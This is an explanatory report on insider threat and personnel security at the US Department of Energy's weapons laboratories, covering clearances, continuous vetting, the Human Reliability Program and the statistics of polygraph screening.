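# Insider Threat and Personnel Security at Department of Energy Laboratories

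## What do the weapons laboratories protect, and who counts as an insider?

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three US national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and keep the existing stockpile in working order. They belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), and some of the people who work there handle weapon designs, plutonium and the software that simulates a nuclear explosion. Personnel security means deciding who may have access to these and who should keep it. A person who passed every check may still do harm, deliberately or by mistake, and security officials call this risk the insider threat.

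### The laboratories and the companies that run them

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, set up the first of the laboratories, Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico in 1943. It now has a workforce of about 14,150 and 13 nuclear facilities, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab*. Livermore, in California, followed in 1952 and had 9,340 employees in October 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025). Sandia has its main site in Albuquerque and others in California, Nevada and Hawaii. Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026) lists its workforce as 16,320. The three laboratories have a combined workforce of roughly 40,000, including several thousand students who will leave within a year or two.

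Of the three laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of the weapon in which the nuclear reactions happen. Sandia designs the non-nuclear components and integrates them with the nuclear package, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory briefing. Los Alamos and Sandia also manufacture some parts. Five other sites do most of the remaining production and testing work, and the eight sites make up what officials call the nuclear security enterprise. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency inside DOE, oversees all eight.

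DOE has 17 national laboratories, and most of them have little to do with nuclear weapons. Thirteen reported to the department's under secretary for science and innovation in 2024, according to the *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), and worked on subjects such as particle physics, fusion and biology. The department therefore writes security rules for laboratories that exist largely to publish research as well as for those that guard plutonium.

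The government owns the weapons laboratories' land, buildings and nuclear material, and hires a contractor to manage each site and employ its staff. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. Bechtel, the University of California, BWXT and Amentum jointly manage the company that runs Livermore, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project. After the war, Congress gave the bomb complex to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material without losing the professors and industrial firms that had made the bomb possible. It settled on these contracts as a compromise, and the Department of Energy still uses them for most of its laboratories.

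As a result, DOE decides whether a weapon designer may see secrets, but a private company hires that designer, supervises the daily work and would be the first to notice a change in behavior. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that NNSA has about 1,800 federal staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees, or about one official for every thirty people. To try to close the gap between federal and contractor staff, DOE puts both through the same clearance process, with some additions for contractors, under *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs clearances.

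GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) gives the best single count for the whole department, with over 13,000 federal employees and over 120,000 contractor employees in 2022. DOE's own 2024 overview lists about 15,700 federal and over 95,000 contractor employees. Its contractor figure covers laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites, while GAO also included "other contractors", which may account for some of the gap. The federal workforce has probably shrunk since. DOE's environmental cleanup office went from 1,272 staff to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, according to an American Nuclear Society report on a later GAO audit. In both department-wide counts, contractor employees outnumber federal ones by at least six to one.

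### What there is to protect

Special nuclear material is the most obviously dangerous item the laboratories protect. It consists of plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. A thief would need it to build a bomb, and it is the hardest part of a bomb to make from scratch. DOE sorts it into categories by how useful it would be to such a thief, and access to Category I requires the higher of DOE's two clearances.

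Weapon components also need protection. Sandia makes neutron generators and electronics, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee makes uranium parts, and the Pantex plant in Texas makes high explosives, according to National Security Science, a Los Alamos magazine. Components can themselves be classified. Federal regulation treats anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals classified information" as classified matter, and a machined part may well reveal its design to someone who measures it.

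The laboratories also protect computer codes. The United States maintains its stockpile "without relying on nuclear explosive testing", as GAO puts it, so designers must use simulations to judge whether an aging or altered weapon would still perform. Livermore runs these simulations on El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and checks its three-dimensional weapon codes against experiments at its giant laser, the National Ignition Facility. Much of what the laboratories know about weapons is therefore stored in software. Software is also much harder to guard than plutonium, because an inventory can reveal that plutonium has been taken from a vault but not that a code has been copied.

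Most of the remaining assets are information, and the legal categories matter because different officials control them:

- **Restricted Data** covers nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and its use in producing energy. The Atomic Energy Act classifies it.
- **Formerly Restricted Data** is still classified, whatever the name suggests. DOE and the Defense Department move information into this category when it mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as where they are deployed, and when ordinary military safeguards will do.
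- **National Security Information** is the ordinary kind of government secret, which officials classify under a presidential order.
- **Sensitive unclassified information** includes guard plans, the layout of nuclear facilities and some weapon design information that DOE has declassified. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* restricts who may pass such material on, even though no clearance is needed to read it.

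The first three also come in levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to how much damage a disclosure would do. To see information in any of them, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that their current work requires the information. The most sensitive weapon data is divided into further compartments.

### Why Restricted Data starts out secret

Ordinarily, government information becomes classified only when an authorized official judges that its release would damage national security and marks it.

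Restricted Data, by contrast, is "born classified", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing special nuclear material or using it to generate energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Because the definition covers all such data, a physicist at Livermore who works out something new about weapon design has a classified result immediately, before any official has reviewed or marked it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), everyone must presume that such a result is Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification has ruled on it.

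The phrase is a little too strong. The physicist's information is only presumed to be classified, and the director can overturn that presumption. The director has to weigh, among other things, how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. Basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are generally presumed to be unclassified. The dates and places of US nuclear tests are also generally unclassified, while detailed weapon designs and ways to sabotage a weapon are generally classified.

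DOE can even classify information that an outsider produced privately, with no government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision. They must do so in writing, and DOE must then publish a notice. For private work, classification therefore seems much less automatic than the phrase "born classified" implies.

Restricted Data has no set date on which it becomes public, as an ordinary secret can. It stays secret until officials determine that they can publish it "without undue risk to the common defense and security", in the words of *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. Even a leak does not change its status. A cleared scientist who finds what looks like Restricted Data in a magazine may not confirm it, correct it or add to it, since a knowledgeable comment could do more damage than the article. An employee can therefore break the rules without taking anything out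 of the building, by talking about something already in print.

### Who counts as an insider

In 2011, President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programs in response to a large leak by an Army intelligence analyst. The US government settled on a common definition of an insider the next year. The national policy that GAO cites defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any government or contractor resource", which includes people, buildings, equipment and networks as well as information. An insider threat is the chance that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States.

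This definition applies regardless of employment. A visiting scientist with a badge is an insider, and so is the person who repairs the air conditioning. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) counts contract personnel as employees for these purposes, and they make up nearly the entire workforce at the weapons laboratories. The definition also applies regardless of intent, so someone who means no harm can be an insider threat.

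The national definition of an insider depends on access, so it leaves out former employees, whose access ends when they leave. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance for all kinds of organizations from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, also covers anyone who once had access or who has knowledge of the organization. This broader definition seems to fit a weapons laboratory better, because a retired designer still knows how the weapon works.

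### Four kinds of insider

Security measures deter people from trying, prevent an attempt from succeeding, detect one that is under way, or allow a response that limits the damage. How useful each type of measure is depends on the insider, and four kinds of insider come up repeatedly.

A spy deliberately takes secrets for a foreign government, often over years. DISA's *Insider Threat* (2024), a training sheet from the Defense Department's network agency, reports that 70 percent of known American spies in one study had volunteered. Warning employees about foreigners who befriend them at conferences will miss the many cases in which the employee makes the first approach. The sheet also reports that 80 percent had shown behavior of security concern. That figure may overstate how many spies an attentive employer could catch, because it covers only spies who were caught, and those who behaved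 oddly were presumably easier to catch.

Spies are also rare, so most employees who show warning signs are probably innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that a workforce of 120,000 contains ten spies, that eight of them show warning signs, and that one in twenty of the other employees shows the same signs because of debt, divorce or drinking. Investigators who followed up every sign would open files on the eight spies and about 6,000 innocent people. Detection is still worthwhile, but it isn't enough on its own. Preventive measures that limit how much any one person can access are more dependable against spies.

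The disgruntled employee usually acts out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion or a dismissal, rather than for foreign pay. The harm may be a leak, sabotaged equipment or violence. This person may have been trustworthy when hired, in which case the background investigation would have found nothing. It helps when a supervisor notices the change, colleagues are willing to mention it, and the laboratory responds early, either by sorting out the grievance or by cutting off access before the dismissal meeting. However, colleagues are often unwilling to speak up. DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders* lists reluctance to turn in a co-worker as one of the reasons insiders escape notice, along with the fact that access controls do not stop people who already have access.

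The careless employee is by far the most common of the four, at least in the figures DOE has released. The department recorded about 250 unclassified insider incidents in 2017, the latest year for which GAO could find data, and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over unclassified systems or leaving security areas unattended. In one of the few malicious cases, an official took nearly $500,000 in bribes. These figures are a poor guide to where the worst damage comes from, because they include only incidents that DOE noticed and could discuss publicly, and a competent spy would not appear in them.

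CISA usefully divides carelessness into negligence and accidents. A negligent employee knows the rule and ignores it, for instance by letting a colleague follow through a locked door without badging in. Discipline can deter negligence, but no penalty will deter an accident such as mistyping an email address. It is better to have a system that blocks the misaddressed email and a quick way to retrieve it when the block fails.

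The last kind of insider is someone an outsider manipulates. The standard example is phishing, in which an employee opens a convincing email and lets malicious software into the network. CISA classifies this as an accident, which it is for the employee, but the outsider planned it and will try again with a better email. Training and filters prevent some attempts. For the rest, security staff need to notice unusual account activity, and the employee needs to report the mistake within minutes. The penalties that deter negligence also discourage reporting, because someone who expects to lose a clearance over one bad click has a reason not to report it.

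DOE uses measures of all four sorts. Investigators vet people before they get access, and a smaller group in the most sensitive jobs also goes through medical and psychological screening. Security staff monitor the networks for intrusions. Around nuclear explosives and other sensitive items, authorized people must keep an unobstructed view of each other or of the item, and armed guards stand ready to respond. The unobstructed-view rule is unusual because it offers some protection against all four kinds of insider. A second person may discourage a spy, stop a saboteur or catch an honest mistake, even if nobody has identified the threat beforehand. The laboratories do not apply the rule to everything, largely because it takes two people to do one person's job.

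## How does a person get and keep a nuclear clearance?

Suppose Livermore hires a physicist to work on weapon simulation codes. The company that runs the laboratory can offer the job, but only a federal official can grant the clearance it requires. The wait for the higher of DOE's two clearances was about five months in early 2026.

### The request and the questionnaire

The laboratory first asks the Department of Energy (DOE) for a clearance and explains why the job needs one. DOE's personnel security order requires the laboratory to describe the physicist's duties and the classified information they involve. The order does not allow stock phrases such as "A security clearance is required to perform contractual duties." The laboratory also may not request clearances to build a pool of cleared staff or to avoid escorting people.

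The physicist must be a US citizen, be at least 18, and have a negative drug test from the 90 days before signing the questionnaire. DOE can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to some classified information, but never to Restricted Data.

The questionnaire, Standard Form 86, asks about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health matters. Officials at several agencies told GAO that applicants typically take three to ten days to fill it in (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). A false answer can be a crime, and it counts against the applicant separately from whatever it was meant to hide. Lying about having smoked marijuana years ago may therefore hurt an applicant's case more than the marijuana use itself would have.

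The laboratory's own reviewers check the form for completeness but may not use it for anything else, and a federal employee must approve it before it goes to the investigators. In the spring of 2026, the investigators returned 2.9 percent of cases across the government, often because fingerprints were missing or the package was incomplete. Each returned case took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming federal vetting.

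### The investigation

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. Its investigators check records and interview the applicant and others, such as neighbors and former colleagues. The FBI investigates people who need access to DOE's special access programs and officials who need Senate confirmation.

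In the meantime, the physicist can usually start on unclassified work. DOE may grant temporary access to classified information only if waiting would seriously delay an essential project and nobody already cleared could do the job. For a temporary Q, officials review the questionnaire, confirm citizenship, and run FBI fingerprint, name and criminal record checks. If something worrying turns up later, DOE can cancel the temporary access, and the physicist cannot appeal.

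### What Q and L permit

DOE grants Q and L clearances for access to nuclear secrets. It also grants the Top Secret and Secret clearances used elsewhere in the government, but those alone do not give access to Restricted Data.

| Clearance | Restricted Data | Other classified information | Special nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | All levels | Up to Top Secret | All categories |
| L | Confidential only | Up to Secret | Categories II and III |
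| Top Secret | None | Up to Top Secret | None |
| Secret | None | Up to Secret | None |

A Q clearance requires the same background investigation as Top Secret, and an L requires the same one as Secret. People often call each pair equivalent, but this is misleading about access. Ordinary military information classified Secret requires only a Secret clearance, while a weapon design classified at the same level requires a Q, and therefore the fuller investigation.

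Even with a Q clearance, a physicist may see only the weapon data that the job requires. Some jobs also require a polygraph or yearly medical and psychological certification.

### How DOE decides

Trained federal staff judge the investigators' report against Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which sets out thirteen national guidelines for clearance decisions. Three concern loyalty and foreign ties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven concern private life and character: sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. The other three cover the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems.

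Each heading lists facts that raise a concern and facts that may ease it. Suppose the physicist stopped paying $30,000 of credit card debt after a divorce. Unpaid debt raises a concern because it may show poor judgment and because someone short of money may be easier to bribe. The concern is weaker if the divorce caused the debt and the physicist has since kept to a repayment plan, and stronger if the physicist had the money and ignored the bills.

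Under the guidelines, officials then judge the "whole person". They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, and whether the conduct leaves them open to pressure. An official can therefore forgive something foolish a person did at 19. But decisions are hard to predict, because the directive doesn't assign weights to these factors and two reasonable officials could disagree about the same debt.

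If DOE has no adverse information about an applicant, it must grant the clearance. If it has some, it can send written questions, interview the applicant, order a credit report or arrange a psychological evaluation. It can also consult its counterintelligence office about foreign connections or unexplained wealth. The directive requires officials to resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

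A few facts nearly settle a case by themselves. The Bond Amendment bars current illegal drug users from Q and L clearances. It also bars people who have served at least a year in prison for a crime, people with a dishonorable discharge and people officially found mentally incompetent. DOE can waive the bar for the last three groups but not for current drug users. Because federal law defines illegal use, the bar applies to current marijuana users even in states that allow the drug.

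Once DOE approves the clearance, the physicist attends a security briefing and signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, before seeing anything classified. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced eight older security orders in August, keeps both requirements and leaves the clearance order in force. The laboratory must also give periodic refresher briefings and a final one when the clearance ends, although the duty of secrecy continues after that.

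### Challenging a denial or suspension

If DOE cannot resolve its doubts, the case moves to administrative review under Part 710 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If the person already holds a clearance, DOE normally suspends it first. The laboratory must then cut off the employee's access to classified information, but it may move the employee to unclassified work.

DOE next sends a notification letter setting out its concerns and the employee's rights. The employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and can bring documents, witnesses and a lawyer. The employee pays for the lawyer, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. A DOE lawyer presents the department's side. The judge must hold a Q clearance.

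Once DOE has raised a legitimate concern, the employee must prove that access would not endanger national security and would clearly serve the national interest. Unlike a criminal defendant, the employee loses if doubt remains. The usual justification is that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a wrong approval could harm the country far more than a wrong denial. But a wrong denial may end a weapon designer's career, since few other employers need the skill.

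Either side can take the judge's decision to an appeal panel. Someone who loses must ordinarily wait at least a year before DOE will consider them again.

The most famous decision from such a hearing concerned J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, suspended his clearance in December 1953. Its letter cited his Communist friends and relatives, his false statements about a 1943 approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case over several weeks in the spring of 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

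Some of the board's reasoning would fit today's guidelines, since lying to security officers about a foreign approach gives them a sound reason for doubt. The objection to Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb is much harder to defend, because it treated a policy disagreement as a security risk. The process was also unfair. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with lawyers, and the defense could not see documents that the commission's lawyer used. In 2022 Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

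Part 710 gives employees firmer protections, but the Secretary can withhold some of them for national security reasons. In 2008 DOE revoked Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni's clearance without a hearing. El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born physicist at a naval reactor laboratory near Pittsburgh, argued that DOE was punishing him for his religion and for speeches criticizing US policy. A federal appeals court rejected his case in 2010 because deciding it would have meant reviewing the merits of a clearance decision, which courts generally will not do.

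### What a cleared person must report

The physicist now has to tell DOE about a good deal of private life. Most reports are due within three working days, and they cover:

- **Foreign ties:** close or continuing relationships with foreigners, foreign bank accounts, property or passports, voting in a foreign election, and close relatives moving to a country DOE considers sensitive. The physicist must report personal trips abroad before leaving.
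- **Money:** bankruptcy, garnished wages, debts more than 120 days overdue, and unusual gains of $10,000 or more, including an inheritance.
- **Police and courts:** arrests and charges, even if prosecutors drop them. Traffic fines under $300 do not count unless alcohol or drugs were involved.
- **Health:** treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and hospitalization for mental health reasons.

Cleared staff must also report one another for heavy drinking, unexplained wealth, or an unwillingness to follow security rules. DOE can revoke the clearance of anyone who fails to report. A physicist who is drinking too much might put off treatment for fear of starting a review. Treatment counts in a person's favor under the guidelines, but employees who don't believe this may still avoid it.

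### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Investigators used to reinvestigate Q holders about every five years and L holders about every ten. An employee who was arrested in the first year and didn't report it could go unnoticed for a long time. The government has replaced most of these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers search records about cleared people throughout their employment. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. DOE's order still calls for a new questionnaire every five years until the department finishes its own transition.

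The automated checks search government and commercial databases for criminal records, credit problems, suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel, links to terrorism and relevant public records. When a match produces an alert, DOE must first make reasonable efforts to confirm that the record belongs to the right person, and it may not act against someone on an unverified report alone. If the problem is real, officials can write to the employee, interview them or order a targeted investigation. They judge what they learn against the same thirteen headings.

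Agencies told GAO (2025) that the reforms had given them better access to real-time information about their staff. The alerts also create work for investigators. Between April and June 2026, the number of pending cases in which they had to follow up an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). These cases leave investigators less time for new applicants, and an alert that waits months for follow-up loses much of its advantage over a five-year check.

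Continuous vetting can find only what someone has recorded. It will miss a cash payment abroad, a growing grievance or a change of political loyalty. It also does not show which files the physicist opened at work, which the laboratory tracks by monitoring its networks separately.

### Speed, and the reform in 2026

The government began its current overhaul of vetting, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018. Investigations have recently become much faster. These are government-wide figures for new cases, since DOE's own times are not broken out:

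| Investigation | July–Sept. 2025, fastest 90% | April–June 2026, fastest 90% | April–June 2026, all cases | Target, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier (includes Q and Top Secret) | 157 days | 67 days | 82 days | 45 days |
| Moderate tier (includes L and Secret) | 68 days | 49 days | 57 days | 15 days |

In the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90 percent of high-tier cases took an average of 148 days from the start of the paperwork, through the investigation, to the final decision. The target was 75 days.

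These numbers are somewhat uncertain. The Performance Accountability Council's main report for the spring quarter put DCSA's pending caseload at 121,000, but the supplement put it at more than 152,000. The supplement also gives shorter times, of 60 and 40 days.

The older figures were less reliable. GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies, including DOE, had supplied for one quarter of 2024, and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. DOE's submission was nearly complete, but it gave two different figures for the number of people with clearances. For the fastest-90-percent measure, DCSA was supposed to drop the slowest tenth of cases once, but it dropped the slowest cases separately for each phase of the process, which made every phase look faster. As a result, much of what the government told Congress and the public about processing times from 2020 to 2024 was too optimistic.

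In July 2026 GAO wrote to the acting Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees clearances, urging action. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) repeats the finding about unreliable data and calls for better computer systems so that agencies can accept each other's clearances. The main new system for background investigations has been in development since 2016. Collins (2026) reported in the trade publication Executive Gov that it still had no reliable schedule in February 2026. The council itself rated the reform's progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

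### Does vetting pick the right people?

The government has mostly measured how quickly it processes clearances, which is easier to measure than how well it decides them. Officials told GAO that they do not use their data to assess progress toward any goal other than timeliness. A useful test would compare people who narrowly passed with people who passed easily to see which group later caused more security incidents. Without such a test, nobody can say how well a past debt or arrest predicts betrayal.

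Vetting probably still does some good. It removes people with serious current problems, such as active drug use, and likely discourages some others from applying. Someone who lies on the questionnaire has also shown a willingness to deceive security officials, which is fairly direct evidence about their trustworthiness.

It is much weaker against someone who changes after being hired, or who has a plausible explanation. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and held a clearance throughout. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary, and told people the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. An automated credit check might not have helped, because a man who pays cash has no overdue debts, so someone had to notice the house and check his story.

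Foreign family ties are a different problem because an applicant can do little about them. A physicist can repay a debt or stop drinking, but cannot reasonably be expected to abandon parents in Shanghai. Under the guidelines, having relatives abroad is not disqualifying in itself. Adjudicators consider whether a relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or divided loyalty, and they give credit for deep ties to the United States. DOE's order adds that dual citizenship alone is not a counterintelligence indicator. Even so, the physicist bears the burden of showing that a foreign government is unlikely to exploit the family, which is hard to demonstrate about any government, especially a secretive one.

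The concern is reasonable because a state that controls a parent's pension or freedom can use that control to pressure the child, and no background check can remove that risk. But most known American spies volunteered, according to the Defense Department training sheet discussed earlier, so pressure through relatives is probably not the usual route. This suggests officials would be wrong to treat foreign relatives alone as a strong warning sign. It does not show that officials can ignore them, since past vetting may have kept out some of the people most exposed to pressure. To settle the question, the government would need to compare clearance decisions and later incidents for people with and without close family abroad. It would first need more reliable records than those GAO found.

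## What extra checks do the most sensitive jobs carry?

A physicist who works on simulation codes at Livermore can usually do the job with a Q clearance. A technician who handles plutonium parts at Los Alamos needs the same clearance and also has to join the Human Reliability Program, in which a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist and security staff reassess the technician every year. Officials use the program mostly to find people who can no longer be trusted with dangerous things. Some people in sensitive posts may also have to take a polygraph, or lie detector test, which officials use to look for spies.

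### Which jobs are in the Human Reliability Program?

DOE created the program by merging two older ones, in the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004). The current rules, known as Part 712, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*. They cover:

- people with access to Category I special nuclear material, the kind most useful to a bomb-maker, and those who guard or transport it
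- people who work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives or certain components
- people who know the weak points in the protection of such shipments
- people in other jobs that could allow comparable damage, if a senior official approves

Before adding a job from the last group, managers have to consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make it unnecessary. If a clerk's desk is inside a plutonium area, for instance, it may be easier to move the desk. The Department of Energy went further in its August 2026 security order, telling contractors to enroll only as many people as they need and to review the list periodically.

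DOE's paperwork filings, the best public evidence on enrollment, suggest that the Human Reliability Program probably has around 11,000 participants, or one in twelve of the people GAO counted at the department in 2022. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program Burden Hours Report* (2009) estimated 11,500 participants in fiscal year 2006 and 10,340 in 2009. The department's *Supporting Statement for the Human Reliability Program*, with figures that seem to date from 2022, lists 41,321 "unduplicated respondents", but this is almost certainly a count of forms. The same filing gives a total of 41,365 forms, at about four per person, and 41,321 people would be nearly a third of the department's workforce. Dividing by four gives about 10,300 contractor employees, and federal employees make up another 5 to 10 percent of participants.

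### The yearly assessment

The technician cannot start the sensitive work until a federal official certifies them, and needs recertification at least every 12 months. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible, which is stricter than the clearance guidelines.

In an annual review, the supervisor considers whether anything they personally know about the technician raises a concern. The rule's examples include arrests, deceit, recurring money trouble, heavy drinking, hostility to colleagues, repeated absence, moodiness and "the appearance of being under unusual stress". Most people going through a divorce would fit at least one of these, so the review depends heavily on the supervisor's judgment. The supervisor must report any concern, but must remove the technician immediately only if they reasonably believe the technician is unreliable.

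A doctor examines the technician and reviews their medical history and medication. The doctor needs a written analysis of the job before starting, because a condition that matters in one job may be harmless in another. Poor color vision, for example, could be a serious problem for someone who has to tell wires apart. A psychologist interviews the technician every year and gives a written psychological test at the start and every three years after that.

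Between these assessments, participants must immediately tell the program's medical staff about any condition that needs medication or treatment, and must see them in person after five consecutive days of sick leave. They must also report worrying behavior by other participants.

Everyone in these jobs takes an initial drug test and an initial alcohol test, then at least one random test of each kind every 12 months. They have two hours to appear after being notified. Managers can order more tests after an accident, or when two of them agree there is reasonable suspicion. Anyone with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual US limit for drivers, must go home and do no program work for at least 24 hours. People who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift.

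In the management review, a program manager considers the results together, and in the security review, a security specialist checks the technician's personnel security file. The program can still refuse certification over a problem DOE has already looked into, even if DOE let the technician keep the Q clearance. As with clearances, officials must resolve any doubt against the technician.

### Removal and the way back

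A supervisor who loses confidence in the technician must immediately stop the technician's work and bar them from the plutonium areas, even under escort. The supervisor then has 24 hours to tell the program manager, who must notify the technician in writing within five business days of directing the temporary removal.

Temporary removal is a precaution, and under the rule it is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. This should make participants less afraid to report their own health problems. Some probably still don't report them, since a temporary removal can become permanent.

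If the program manager decides the technician is still reliable, the technician goes back to work. Otherwise the case goes to more senior federal officials, who can reinstate the technician, require treatment first, or revoke the certification. Someone who completes an approved drug or alcohol program can return but must undergo unannounced tests and counseling for the next three years.

After a revocation, the technician has 20 working days to request either reconsideration by the site's senior federal manager or a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, the technician must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify a return. The judge will not consider evidence that the technician has reformed since the decision. A technician with a drinking problem therefore has much more to gain from treatment before a revocation than after it.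 Either side can ask a DOE under secretary to review the judge's ruling.

DOE does not seem to publish how many people it removes each year, and outsiders can learn little about how well the program runs. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program* (2015) examined allegations of sabotage and mishandling of the program in the office that transports nuclear weapons. The inspectors looked at revocations in the same office the next year. In 2024 they audited the program at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, but withheld the report because it contains sensitive nuclear information.

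Noonan and Dunning (2025) say in *Crafting a Self-Assessment Framework for Ongoing Evaluation of Insider Threat Mitigation Programs* that nuclear facilities have no standard method for measuring whether their insider programs work. The program's design is no substitute for such data, but it suggests where the program should help most. Yearly contact with a doctor and a supervisor gives the laboratory a decent chance of noticing a drinking problem or a growing grievance. It gives much less protection against a spy who is healthy, sober and well liked.

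The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made Part 712 expire after five years unless the department renewed it. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), DOE withdrew the measure in July after critical comments, but a matching proposal could still bring it back.

### Why Congress ordered polygraphs

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In the version DOE adopted for screening, the examiner told the person to answer some harmless questions falsely, such as whether they had ever broken a traffic law. The examiner compared the person's reactions to these questions with their reactions to questions about spying and sabotage. Stronger reactions to the spying and sabotage questions counted as a sign of deception.

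No bodily reaction occurs only when people lie. An honest physicist may react strongly to a question about espionage because a wrong result could end their career. A spy can exaggerate their reactions to the harmless questions, for example by biting their tongue, so that their reactions to the spying questions no longer stand out.

DOE used polygraphs sparingly until 1999. That year, Congress was alarmed by reports of Chinese nuclear espionage and by the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whose polygraph results officials interpreted in opposite ways. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 required polygraphs for people in DOE's high-risk programs, and the next year's act widened the requirement. DOE later said the requirement could have covered more than 20,000 people.

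Scientists at the weapons laboratories objected strongly, including at DOE's public hearings in September 1999. They argued that the test had little scientific support, that it would falsely implicate loyal employees, and that talented people would leave or never apply. A panel of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia reviewed the research and was also skeptical. DOE then asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, to study the evidence.

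### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), drew on 57 studies that met its minimum standards. Most took place in laboratories, where volunteers committed a mock crime and tried to conceal it. A few used real criminal investigations. Very little of the research concerned screening, in which the examiner has no particular crime to ask about and most people have nothing serious to hide.

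The committee measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory data and 0.89 in the field data. The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people untrained in beating them. It expected screening to be less accurate.

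To show what this would mean for a large workforce, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and gave the test a generous score of 0.90. An examiner can still choose how strong a reaction counts as failing. The committee worked out the results for a strict setting, which catches most of the spies, and for a lenient one, which spares most innocent people:

| Result | Strict: spies | Strict: innocent | Lenient: spies | Lenient: innocent |
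|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 |

With the strict setting, 1,606 people fail, including eight of the ten spies, so about 200 innocent people fail for every spy caught. With the lenient setting, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

The strict setting wrongly fails only 16 percent of innocent people, but they outnumber the spies 999 to one and so make up nearly all the failures. If *p* is the share of spies in the workforce, *s* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, then the chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

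*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so the chance that a person who fails is guilty is about 0.5 percent. If police instead tested a group of suspects of whom half were guilty, with the same *s* and *f*, that chance would be 83 percent. The same test can therefore be fairly informative in a criminal investigation but nearly useless as proof against an employee picked for routine screening.

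A pass is not very reassuring either. One in 1,000 of all employees is a spy, compared with about one in 1,245 of those who pass at the lenient setting.

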